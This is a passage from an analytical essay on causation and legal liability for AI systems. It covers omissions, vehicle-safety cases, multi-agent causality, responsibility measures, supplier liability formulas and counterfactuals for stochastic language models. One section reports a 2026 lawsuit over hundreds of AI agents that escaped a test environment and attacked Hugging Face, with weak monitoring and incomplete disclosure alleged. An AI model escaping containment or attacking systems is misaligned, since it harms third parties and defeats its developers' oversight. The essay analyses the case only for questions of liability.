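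Wright also corrects the usual account of *Saunders System v. Adams*, which he himself had earlier repeated. The Alabama court found too little evidence that the brakes were defective. It did not clear the rental company on the ground that the driver never braked, and apparently nobody had sued the driver. So although *Saunders* is the most famous example of two omissions that were each sufficient for the harm, it is no authority on how to treat such omissions.

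Enno Fischer doubts that either omission takes priority. Suppose a fielder catches a ball that was heading for a window with a solid brick wall in front of it. If whatever interrupts a process first is the cause, the fielder saved the window, which is implausible because the wall would have stopped the ball anyway. Nor would anyone say that the wall saved the window, since the ball never reached the wall. Fischer concludes that the company and the driver have the same causal status unless further facts distinguish them, and that causal models are useful mainly for showing which facts would do so.

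More facts about the overdose might reveal a but-for cause. If a loud alarm would have caught even this nurse's attention, the alert's silence was a but-for cause. If the nurse stopped reading alerts because the supplier's software had produced hundreds of false ones, a careful supplier would have prevented both omissions, and the software's bad design was a but-for cause.

The nurse might also have been able to prevent the overdose without the alert, by checking the dose in a reference book, much as the driver could have steered away in Enno Fischer's version of the braking case. Failing to check is then a but-for cause. Whether the alert's silence is also part of a cause depends on how the model represents the nurse's actions. If the model has separate variables for reading alerts and checking doses, the silence is still part of a cause. If it has one variable for everything the nurse does,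 the silence is not, because changing that variable alone prevents the overdose and a cause cannot have unnecessary parts. Using a single variable would therefore help the supplier.

The closest precedents are product cases in which the manufacturer left out a warning and the user would not have read it. In *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Baker*, a Louisiana case from 1987, a manufacturer failed to pass on clearer instructions for a fireplace. A carpenter installed the fireplace wrongly without reading most of the confusing instructions he had, and the house caught fire. The court held the carpenter liable but not the manufacturer, because the carpenter would not have read the clearer instructions either. By the same reasoning, the carpenter could have argued that reading the confusing instructions would not have helped.

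David Fischer found that other American courts avoid this result in different ways. Some ask only whether the product caused the injury, not whether a warning would have prevented it. Some presume that the user would have read and followed a proper warning, though a manufacturer can often rebut this by proving the user read nothing. Oklahoma uses the same presumption but asks what a reasonable person would have done rather than what this user would have done. Under that rule, the patient could win against the alert's supplier if a reasonable nurse would have read the alert, even though this nurse would not have.

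Courts have some reason to treat omissions differently from fires. When two fires merge, each visibly burns part of the house, whereas any path we can trace from an alert that failed to sound to the patient also runs through the nurse. This difference may explain a reluctance to call either omission a cause, but it does not justify calling one the cause and excusing the other.

Counting both as causes seems better than counting neither, at least if the supplier and the nurse were both at fault. If neither counts, each can use the other's carelessness as a defence, and the supplier has less reason to repair an alert that nurses ignore. If the nurse was not at fault, a court could still count the silence as a cause and then consider whether to excuse the supplier because the patient was no worse off. The problem largely disappears if the hospital is responsible for both the alert and the nurse,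 because the patient can then ask what would have happened if the hospital had got both right.

### Safeguards that work independently

The alert and the nurse formed a chain in which both links had to work. Designers of AI systems often try to provide independent safeguards instead, any one of which can prevent the harm. The harm then happens only if every safeguard fails, just as the fire in the wet forest needed both the lightning and the match. Each failure is therefore a but-for cause of the harm.

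Wright discusses a Florida crash in which a Tesla driver bent down to pick up a phone and missed a stop sign. The car's automatic braking might have prevented the crash, but Tesla's design let the driver override it by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 a jury found both Tesla and the driver liable. Wright agrees with the verdict, because either an attentive driver or a car that braked regardless of the accelerator would have prevented the collision. Tesla had also failed to make sure the driver watched the road, which Wright counts as a but-for cause only if a driver who was watching would have braked in time.

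The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved so many failures that it can look overdetermined. A Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system hit Elaine Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for the next second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

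The car had two other safeguards. A safety operator was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, but was looking at a phone. Volvo's emergency braking could have intervened, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, to keep the two from interfering.

| If only this had been different | Would Herzberg have escaped death? |
|---|---|
| The operator had watched the road | Probably. The Board thought an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. |
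| Volvo's braking had been on | Probably. In Volvo's simulations it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed below 10 miles per hour in the others. |
| Uber's system had not suppressed braking | Uncertain. It was too late for the system to avoid hitting her, but braking might have made the impact survivable. |

On this evidence the crash was not overdetermined. The operator's inattention and the disabling of the Volvo system were each probably but-for causes of the death, and so causes under the other tests too. Whether the suppressed braking was also a cause depends on how hard the car could have braked in the last second and what impact speed the victim would have survived. An expert could estimate both, but choosing a different definition of causation would not help.

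Human oversight and programming can both be but-for causes, so a court would not have to choose between them. The Board did rank the causes, naming the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision as contributing factors. None of the three tests supports that ranking. A trial might have examined it, but Uber settled with the family, prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, which does not require proof that the defendant caused the death.

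### Agents that react to each other

In the loan case, each model reaches its answer without seeing the others. AI agents that work in sequence often act on what other agents have just done, so changing one action may change all the later ones. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that neither the but-for test nor the modified Halpern–Pearl definition handles this dependence properly. The processes named in the title are a standard mathematical model of several agents acting over time, each with only partial information.

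In one example against the but-for test, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will poison it unless it already contains poison. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, the assassin would have used the second chance, so the first poisoning alone is not a but-for cause. To prevent the death, one would have to control both decisions. If the test allows causes with several parts, the cause is "poisoned the water the first time and did not poison it the second time". It is strange to count not poisoning the water as part of the cause of death. The Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this by holding the second decision fixed, which leaves the first poisoning as the cause.

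Their other example goes the opposite way. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and chooses the water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If we hold the poison in the wine fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the Halpern–Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water. The bodyguard could not have prevented the death, and the but-for test correctly counts only the assassin's choice as a cause. Ranking worlds by normality doesn't help. If a world where the assassin poisons the drink with the antidote in it is abnormal, the assassin's choice stops being a cause too, and the death has no cause.

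Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that gives the expected answer in both examples. It works in three steps:

1. Find a smallest set of actions that one would have to control to prevent the outcome.
2. For each action, compare the information its agent actually had with the information it would have had in the alternative.
3. If the information is the same, the action belongs to the cause. If it differs, the action is only part of the contingency.

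In the water example, the smallest set contains both decisions. Only the first poisoning is the cause, because the assassin would have had different information at the second chance: the water would have been unpoisoned. In the antidote example, controlling the assassin's choice is enough, so the set does not include the bodyguard's choice.

Under the definition, only the earlier deletion is a cause in the file case, because the second agent would have found the file still there if the first had not deleted it. For the overdose, the answer depends on what the nurse would have seen. This nurse closes alerts unread but would have seen one appear, so the missing alert is the only cause. If the nurse had hidden the alert window and would not have seen an alert, the two omissions are a joint cause. This distinction seems sensible, although a lawyer might find it odd to treat a nurse who sees alerts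 and ignores them more leniently than one who never sees them.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how often the definitions disagree, using a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes. They controlled one team and examined games it failed to win, 50 for each of five deck sizes. With six cards per player, their team took 12 actions in a game. In at least half of these games, the Halpern–Pearl definition included in causes two or more actions that should have been contingencies under the new definition, and the but-for test included three or more. A simple five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 pairs of a cause and the alternative that revealed it, even though the search considered only combinations of up to four actions.

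These figures show that the choice of definition often matters, but they do not show that the new one is right, because the researchers counted errors by the rules behind their own definition. They also assumed they knew every agent's decision rule and every random event in the game, and someone investigating real AI agents would know neither for certain. Two causal models can predict the same probabilities for an agent's behaviour but give different answers about what it would have done on a particular occasion.

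### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved far more agents than any of these examples. About 700 OpenAI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit California filed on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intruders reached five customer datasets.

Probably few of the agents were individually necessary, unless some contributed something the others could not replace. Suppose that any 50 of the 700 could have carried out the attack. Then, as with the seven polluters, no agent was a but-for cause, but the NESS test counts every agent as a cause and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts each as part of a cause. These results would not help a court much, because the agents cannot be defendants.

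OpenAI's conduct is easier to assess. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the description of the AI as "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If a secure environment would have kept all the agents off the internet, the flawed one was a but-for cause of the attack, no matter how many of the agents were superfluous. OpenAI is like the gang leader whose followers all shoot the same victim, except that the agents, unlike the followers, cannot be held liable.

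For each alleged failure, we still have to ask what would have happened without it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Better monitoring would have prevented the attack only if staff had acted on those earlier signs. If staff had noticed nothing until the attack began, a quick response could still have shortened it, so poor monitoring might be a but-for cause of only some of the damage.

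The causal link is weaker for the claim that OpenAI misled the public. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Fuller disclosure might have led regulators or customers to demand better security before July, but that would be hard to prove, and the state may not have to. It is seeking court orders, repayment of improper gains and penalties of $2,500 per violation, not compensation for Hugging Face's losses. The penalties depend on whether OpenAI broke the law on unfair business practices, not on who suffered as a result.

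*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a statement in which an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI's public response has not focused on causation. If other careful labs could not have contained such agents either, that might help OpenAI show that it was not at fault. But OpenAI's choices would still have made a difference, because the agents could not have attacked anyone if it had not run the test.

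## Dividing liability by calculation

When several parties have caused the same injury, a test of causation doesn't determine how much each should pay, because it only sorts factors into causes and non-causes. Computer scientists have therefore tried to assign numbers to causes, first to measure responsibility and more recently to divide the cost of an accident among suppliers.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

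Halpern and Hana Chockler proposed a measure in 2004 that builds on the Halpern–Pearl definition. The *degree of responsibility* of A for B is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before B depends on A. For a but-for cause, N is 0 and the degree is 1. If A is not a cause of B, the degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five votes would have to change to make the result 6–5, and then any one of the six remaining supporters could reverse it by changing their vote. Each of the 11 voters therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, no other vote has to change first, so each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

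The same arithmetic works for cases from earlier sections:

| Case | N | Degree for each factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Overdose: bad recommendation and silent alert | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Loan: three wrong rejections, two enough | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| River: seven units of pollution, five enough | 2 | 1/3 | 7/3 |

The degrees don't add up to 1, so they are not shares. Dividing each by the total would fix that, but in all of these cases it splits the damages equally. It would also split them equally between a company that dumped 100 kilograms of pollutant and one that dumped 60, if it took 120 kilograms to kill the fish.

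The degree of responsibility also ignores what people knew. Halpern imagines a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor may have a degree of responsibility of 1, but perhaps deserves no blame if he didn't know the drug was dangerous for such patients. Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. Halpern adds that a court may care more about what the doctor should have known, in which case the average uses the probabilities he should have assigned.

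His example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but nobody knows which is which. The prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Blame gives a more sensible answer than causation in one of the pollution cases. Suppose it takes 80 kilograms of pollutant to kill the fish, and one company dumps 100 while another dumps 60. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the smaller polluter is not a cause of the fish's death. But if it thought the larger company was equally likely to dump 50 or 100, its degree of blame is 1/2, because the death would depend on its 60 kilograms only if the larger company dumped 50.

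The degree of blame would be a poor formula for damages, though. Nine marksmen who fired blanks would owe money for a death they did not cause, much like the companies that had to pay under *Hymowitz* even if they had not made the claimant's pills. The degree of blame also depends on how likely the harm seemed beforehand. If a developer should have expected its dosing tool to injure one patient in 10,000, the developer's degree of blame for any one injury is at most 1/10,000, however careless it was.

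Beckers objects to a related measure by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which counts how much a person's action raised the probability of the outcome, according to that person's own beliefs. Suppose all ten marksmen have live bullets and each is certain that the others will kill the prisoner. Each believes his own shot makes the death no more likely, so nobody is responsible under this measure, which Beckers finds unacceptable. Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids this by giving each marksman a degree of responsibility of 1/10. Beckers would add a second term for how much the action raised the probability of *causing* the death, multiplied by a weight, α. The theory does not supply α, so a court would have to choose it.

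### Harm and the default

Damages depend on how badly the victim was hurt as well as on who caused it. Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* (2026), restate a definition of harm that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern developed with causal models. It scores outcomes from 0 to 1 by how good they are for the person affected. An action harms the person if it caused the actual outcome instead of a better one, and the amount of harm is

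min(d, u′) − u,

or zero if that is negative. Here u is the score of what happened, u′ is the score of what would have happened under the alternative action, and d is a default. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the largest harm counts.

The default stops a missed benefit from counting as a harm. Suppose a patient who receives ordinary treatment ends up at 0.7, while an experimental treatment would have led to 0.9. Without a default, a doctor who gives the ordinary treatment does 0.2 of harm. With a default of 0.7, the doctor does none, because min(0.7, 0.9) − 0.7 = 0. If an overdose leaves the patient at 0.3, the harm is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, even though the experimental treatment would have left the patient 0.6 better off.

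The amount of harm then depends on the default, so it matters who sets it. Suppose the bank's scoring models wrongly reject a good applicant, whose utility would be 0.8 with the loan and is 0.5 without it. If the default is the applicant's position before applying, the refusal did no harm. If it is the position after a correct decision, the refusal did 0.3 of harm. Choosing between these defaults requires knowing what the bank owed the applicant, which cannot be determined from the causal model.

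### Repairing the components one at a time

Aryan and colleagues designed their own method for contracts between a manufacturer and its suppliers. A carmaker that has compensated crash victims will want to recover money from whoever made the faulty parts. The contract would state what each component must do and how to divide the loss if the system fails.

The method compares each component's specification, meaning what it is supposed to do, with what it actually does. It also needs a precise definition of failure. The calculation then has four steps:

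1. In a causal model of the system, replace faulty components with their specifications and recalculate the outcome. This counts as repairing them.
2. Find every smallest set of components whose repair would have prevented the failure.
3. For each component in such a set, repair only the others and measure how far the system still is past the point of failure. This is the difference the component's own repair makes.
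4. Average these figures over all the sets the component belongs to, and scale the averages so that they add up to 1.

The calculation is based on the but-for test: whether the harm would still have happened if a component had been repaired. It extends the test to repairing several components at once. The specification determines what the actual component is compared with, which the Halpern–Pearl definition leaves open.

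Their main example is an automatic emergency braking system with four components. A measures speed, B measures how near the obstacle is, C supplies a braking coefficient, and D calculates the braking force. A, B and C should each give 10, but A and B each give 20 and C gives 18. D should take the largest of the products AB, AC and BC and add 10, but it adds 20. The system fails if the force reaches 250, which is more than the brakes' machinery can tolerate.

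If every component met its specification, the force would be 100 + 10 = 110. The actual force is 400 + 20 = 420, which is 170 over the limit. Repairs change it as follows:

| Repaired | Largest product | Force | Excess over 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 420 | 170 |
| A | 360 | 380 | 130 |
| B | 360 | 380 | 130 |
| C | 400 | 420 | 170 |
| D | 400 | 410 | 160 |
| A and B | 180 | 200 | 0 |
| A and C | 200 | 220 | 0 |
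| B and C | 200 | 220 | 0 |
| D and any one other | 360 or 400 | 370 or 410 | 120 or 160 |

No single repair is enough. The smallest sets that prevent the failure are A and B, A and C, and B and C.

A's share depends on how much it contributes to each of its two pairs. In the pair A and B, repairing B alone leaves an excess of 130, and repairing A as well removes it, so A contributes 130. In the pair A and C, repairing C alone leaves an excess of 170, so A contributes 170. A's average contribution is 150, and by symmetry so is B's. C contributes 130 to each of its two pairs. The three averages add up to 430. Dividing each average by 430 and truncating to three decimals gives A and B 0.348 each and C 0.302.

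D gets 0, although it is faulty too, because its extra 10 units never made the difference in whether the system failed. If the limit were lower, so that a force of 215 was already too much, repairing A and C would leave 220, and one would have to repair D as well. D's share would then be about 1 percent, which seems reasonable for an error that barely mattered.

Real specifications usually allow some tolerance. In an extended version of the method, a repair moves the component's output only to the nearest permitted value. In one example, this version assigns about 80 percent of the liability to a speedometer that reads 5 metres per second too high, with a tolerance of 1, and the rest to a less inaccurate radar.

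Aryan and colleagues also prove that their calculation is closely related to the definition of harm. If only single repairs are considered, and repairing one component alone would have prevented the failure, that component's liability is proportional to the harm it did, measured without a default to cap it. The specification, instead of the default, determines what the outcome is compared with.

### Comparison with Shapley values

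The established way to divide a joint result is the Shapley value, from game theory. Legal scholars have applied it to damages by treating the wrongdoers as players. For the braking system, one would repair the four components in every possible order, record how much of the excess each repair removes, and average over the 24 orders. A and B each get about 36 percent, C gets 25 percent and D gets 3 percent. D gets a share because in some orders its repair removes 10 units of excess force before the other repairs have eliminated the excess.

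The two methods can disagree much more than this. Suppose a car's control unit and both of its sensors are faulty, and the car would have avoided a crash only if the control unit and at least one sensor had worked. In four of the six possible orders of repair, repairing the control unit is the step that prevents the crash, so its Shapley value is 2/3 and each sensor's is 1/6. Under Aryan and colleagues' method, all three get 1/3, because the method averages over the sets a component belongs to, regardless of how many there are. The Shapley division looks fairer here, since no set of repairs prevents the crash without the control unit.

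The newer method's advantage is speed. With 14 components, a full Shapley calculation has to consider 16,384 combinations of repairs. Aryan and colleagues consider only sets up to a fixed size, and a limit of three components leaves 469 sets. They justify the limit with evidence that faults in real systems rarely interact in groups larger than three.

To measure how much this reduces accuracy, they generated random systems of 5 to 14 components and compared the two methods on 1,000 systems for each combination of system size and set limit. For every combination, the methods gave identical shares in at least three-quarters of the cases. The table shows how often the two methods' results differed markedly, meaning that the differences in the components' shares added up to more than 0.4.

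| Largest set of repairs considered | Cases with a marked difference, depending on system size |
|---|---|
| One component | 0.7 to 4.0 percent |
| Two components | 0.4 to 18.3 percent |
| Three components | 0 to 7.3 percent |

These figures are the share of cases in which the methods disagree a lot. Aryan and colleagues call them "p-values" and conclude from the low ones that the methods do not differ significantly. A p-value in the usual sense is instead the probability of getting results at least as extreme as the observed ones if there were no real difference, so a low p-value is evidence *for* a difference. A difference of 0.4 between the methods moves a fifth of the loss from some suppliers to others, or $20 million of a $100 million judgment.

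The test systems were also synthetic and linear, with each component multiplying its inputs by random numbers and adding up the results. Even the braking example is more complicated. For systems of eight or more components, the crudest version, which considers only single repairs, differed from Shapley less often than the version that considers sets of up to three. This suggests that few of the test failures involved interacting faults, where suppliers would most need a formula.

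### How a jury divided a crash

Courts rarely calculate shares like this. As Aryan and colleagues describe it, a court first separates any parts of the damage that have different causes, then divides each remaining part, often by comparing how much the parties were at fault.

A Florida jury had to make such a comparison in *Benavides v. Tesla*. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo in April 2019 when he bent down for his phone. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

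Reuters (2025) reported that the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share of the award, although he had already settled with the family for an undisclosed sum (The New York Times, *Tesla ordered by Florida jury to pay $243 million*, 2025). Dividing responsibility therefore reduced the victims' compensation a great deal. Under the EU's new directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would have owed them the full compensation, whatever the driver's share.

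The 67–33 split is hard to derive from a causal model. If Wright is right that either an attentive driver or a better car would have prevented the collision, McGee's conduct and Tesla's design each have a degree of responsibility of 1, so an equal split would follow. The jury presumably gave McGee more because he was speeding and not looking at the road. But it had no similar measure of Tesla's fault, so it had to compare a careless driver with a defective product without a common standard. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, points out that the case went to trial only on strict liability and that the jury made no specific findings about how blameworthy the company was.

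The percentages may also affect the punitive damages. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that it should owe none, and that Florida law in any case caps them at three times the compensatory damages left after subtracting the driver's share, or about $128 million. On this reading, each percentage point of responsibility assigned to Tesla would add $1.29 million in compensation and up to $3.87 million in punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation agrees with Tesla that there should be no punitive damages, partly because the jury held someone else mainly responsible.

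In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict because the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the regional federal appeals court. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, filed a brief asking that court to throw out the verdict. The Chamber (2026) lists the case as pending.

A formula would have given both sides a reason for the split, and a jury does not have to give one. But an equal division would have ignored the difference between a driver who knew he had taken his eyes off the road and a company whose system let him do it. Most people would want the division to reflect that difference, even if they disagreed about who should bear the larger share.

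### Components that meet a bad specification

Aryan and colleagues' method could not have divided the liability in *Benavides* at all. It treats outside influences, including what other people do, as given, so it has no share to assign to a driver. It would also have had nothing to assign to Tesla. According to Tesla's motion, the victims' lawyers alleged three design defects:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on roads like that one.
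- The car checked whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, but did not use a camera to monitor attention.
- The automatic brakes responded only to obstacles in the car's own lane.

These were all choices about what the car should do. The court had already ruled for Tesla on a separate claim of defective manufacture, according to Midpage (2025), a site that summarizes court cases. If every component did what Tesla had specified, replacing components with their specifications changes nothing. No set of these repairs prevents the crash, so the last step of the calculation divides by zero.

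Aryan and colleagues prove that a component that meets its specification never receives a share of the liability, whatever else went wrong. This rule is sensible between a manufacturer and its suppliers. A supplier that delivers exactly what the carmaker ordered should not have to pay for the carmaker's bad design, and the carmaker can bear that part of the loss.

Outside such contracts, the rule can free a careless party from liability. Suppose the hospital had ordered an alert that fires only at 20 times the correct dose, which no careful hospital would do. The tool recommends ten times the correct dose, and the alert stays silent. Repairing the alert would change nothing because it already works as specified. Repairing the tool would prevent the overdose, so the tool's developer bears all the liability. Under the but-for test, the hospital's choice of limit was also a cause, because a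 low enough limit would have saved the patient.

The same problem arises in the Tempe crash, which Aryan and colleagues cite as an example of the failures they mean. Uber had deliberately programmed its system to suppress braking for a second, so the system met its specification when it did so.

They leave design flaws to future work. One could replace the actual specification with the one a careful designer would have written, but the parties would then dispute what that specification should be. In *Benavides*, Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 had all the features the victims' experts wanted, and that none could have avoided the crash. Its expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from that year. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) excluded daytime tests in which the cars approached a target from behind at 25 miles per hour, because they were too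 unlike the crash. It admitted the night-time tests at about 60 miles per hour, although the cars' driver-assistance systems were off. Whether that comparison was fair depended on whether McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, which was also disputed.

Machine-learning systems often have no specification precise enough to use. Repairing the dosing tool in a model would require a function that gives the correct dose for every patient, and a hospital with such a function would not need the tool. A permitted range of doses is easier to specify, and the version of the method with tolerances could use it. It is much less clear what range one could specify for a chatbot's medical advice.

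## What the AI would have produced otherwise

If a machine always responds to the same input in the same way, an expert can find out what would have happened by changing the input and running it again. A language model can give different replies to the same question, so a rerun shows only what it might have produced on the day someone was hurt. Every test of causation requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, yet two experts can draw opposite conclusions from the same reruns.

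### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 70 and 30 percent at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become about 84 and 16 percent, and at 0 the model always picks the more likely token.

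The random numbers usually come from a formula whose results only look random. The formula starts from a number called the seed, which might be the time of day, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. An engineer who knew the seed and every other detail could therefore reproduce a reply exactly. This is rarely possible in practice because a language model keeps no record of the steps in its computation (Beckers 2025, *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*). Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee the same reply from a model on a company's shared servers. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah 2026) attributes this to small rounding differences that depend on how many requests the servers process together.

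### Keeping the draw or running the model again

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot and carelessly leaves out an instruction to refer questions about mixing medicines to a pharmacist. A customer asks such a question, follows a harmful reply and falls ill. What would the chatbot have replied if the pharmacy had included the instruction?

In 2025 Chatzi and colleagues and, separately, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed to change the prompt but keep the random draw. Both groups use the Gumbel-max method, which Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) summarize in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*. At each step, the computer adds a random number to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

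next token = the token v with the largest λ(v) + U(v)

Here λ(v) is the score that the model gives token v, and U(v) is the random number. If these numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. To find a counterfactual reply, we work out which random numbers could have produced the actual reply, change the prompt, and add those numbers to the new scores.

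This keeps the counterfactual reply close to the actual one. A chosen token probably had a high random number, which makes it more likely to be chosen again under the new prompt. The method also satisfies counterfactual stability, which means that another outcome can replace the actual one only if the new prompt raises the ratio of its probability to the actual outcome's.

Beckers would run the model afresh on the changed prompt. On this view the randomness is real chance, and we cannot infer from the actual reply how the model would have responded to a different prompt. If the seed came from the clock, an exact replay of the changed prompt might give one answer with Tuesday's seed and another with Wednesday's, although the day is irrelevant to the question. Running the model afresh also works with commercial models whose inner workings are secret, while the Gumbel-max method needs access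 to the sampling process and changes it.

The choice of whether to hold the random draw fixed also arises under the other tests of causation. In a Halpern–Pearl model, a modeller who puts the draw in the context holds it fixed, because the context never changes. The NESS test requires a set of conditions sufficient for the harmful reply, and no set is sufficient without the draw.

### One harmful reply

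Suppose the pharmacy's expert asks the chatbot the customer's question thousands of times. The chatbot gives a harmful reply in 30 percent of runs without the instruction and in 20 percent with it. For simplicity, each reply counts as a single draw with two possible results, harmful or harmless.

If we run the model afresh with the instruction, the reply is harmless 80 percent of the time. The instruction would therefore have prevented the harm with probability 0.8, which is enough for the customer to prove causation on the balance of probabilities.

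We can picture the draw as a number between 0 and 1 that stays the same with or without the instruction. Without the instruction, the reply is harmful if the number is below 0.30. With it, the reply is harmful only if the number is below 0.20. The actual reply was harmful, so the number was below 0.30. The chance that it was between 0.20 and 0.30, where the instruction would have prevented a harmful reply, is 0.10/0.30 = 1/3, so the customer loses. The Gumbel-max method gives the same figure when there are only two possible results.

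The difference is easier to see with 1,000 customers who ask the same question:

| What each customer would receive | Draw kept | Model run afresh |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful reply with or without the instruction | 200 | 60 |
| A harmful reply only without the instruction | 100 | 240 |
| A harmful reply only with the instruction | 0 | 140 |
| A harmless reply either way | 700 | 560 |

Both columns fit the expert's finding of 300 harmful replies without the instruction and 200 with it. More testing could not show which column is right, because nobody can observe the same occasion both with and without the instruction. In both columns, the omission led to 100 extra harmful replies. But if the model runs afresh, the omission harmed 240 customers and spared 140 others. A pharmacy that had to compensate all 240 would get no credit for the 140 spared.

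The two methods agree in some cases. Keep the rate without the instruction at 30 percent and vary the rate with it:

| Harmful replies with the instruction | Chance of prevention, draw kept | Chance of prevention, model run afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 10 percent | 2/3 | 0.9 |
| 20 percent | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| 30 percent | 0 | 0.7 |
| 40 percent | 0 | 0.6 |

The last two rows show a serious problem with using fresh runs to decide liability. On this test, an instruction that has no effect would probably have prevented the harm, because another run would probably have turned out better. The same is true of an instruction that makes harmful replies *more* common. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 runs, nearly any change to the prompt passes the but-for test, even an extra comma. Omitting such an instruction is like the delay that put a train in the path of a flood,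 in that it passes the but-for test but did not make the harm more likely.

Moore's rule that an act is not a cause unless it made the harm more likely would exclude the useless instruction. Beckers's framework can exclude it too, if the user restricts fresh runs to outcomes that satisfy counterfactual stability. But liability could then depend on a tenth of a percentage point, which no court would want. An instruction that leaves the rate at 30 percent would have no chance of preventing the harm, while one that lowers it to 29.9 percent would have a chance of about 0.7.

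Keeping the draw has its own problem, which is that there are many ways to turn a random number into a reply. Suppose the chatbot has three possible replies, and the computer gives each a range of numbers in the order of this table:

| Reply | Range without the instruction | Range with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Gives harmful advice | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
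| Refers the customer to a pharmacist | 0.70 to 1 | 0.30 to 1 |

Harmful advice still has probabilities of 30 and 20 percent, but its two ranges do not overlap, so the instruction would certainly have prevented the harm. If the computer lists harmful advice first, the chance that the instruction would have prevented the harm is 1/3 again. Liability should not depend on the order of the list. The Gumbel-max method does not depend on it. However, Beckers notes that other methods also satisfy counterfactual stability and can give very different answers.

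Real replies contain many tokens, which makes the Gumbel-max method harder to defend. Pona and colleagues object that it preserves the tokens instead of their meaning. In their example, an agent in a text game sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the agent had met a lion instead, option 2 would have meant facing it. Reusing the same random draw makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, even though its original choice was cautious. Pona and colleagues instead keep fixed whether the action is cautious or brave, and find the action that fits. A court would also care whether the advice was dangerous, not how exactly it was worded, but someone has to choose the categories of meaning.

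For liability, 1/3 seems the better starting point because it is the share of harmful replies that the omission added. It is still an assumption about something no one can observe, and an expert who presents either figure as a test result overstates the evidence.

### Bounds and doubled risk

The disputed quantity is the *probability of necessity*, the chance that the harm would not have happened without the breach, given that both happened. Let p be the rate of harm with the breach and q the rate without it. If an experiment changes nothing except the breach, then

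(p − q)/p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − q)/p,

where we replace a lower bound below 0 by 0 and an upper bound above 1 by 1. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived more general bounds in 2000. For the chatbot, the lower bound is 1/3. The upper bound is 0.8/0.3, which is more than 1, so it becomes 1. The test results alone are compatible with any figure from 1/3 to 1.

The table of 1,000 customers shows where these bounds come from. Without the instruction, 300 customers receive harmful replies. At most 200 of them would also have received a harmful reply with the instruction, so the instruction would have helped at least 100. Possibly none of them would have, in which case it would have helped all 300.

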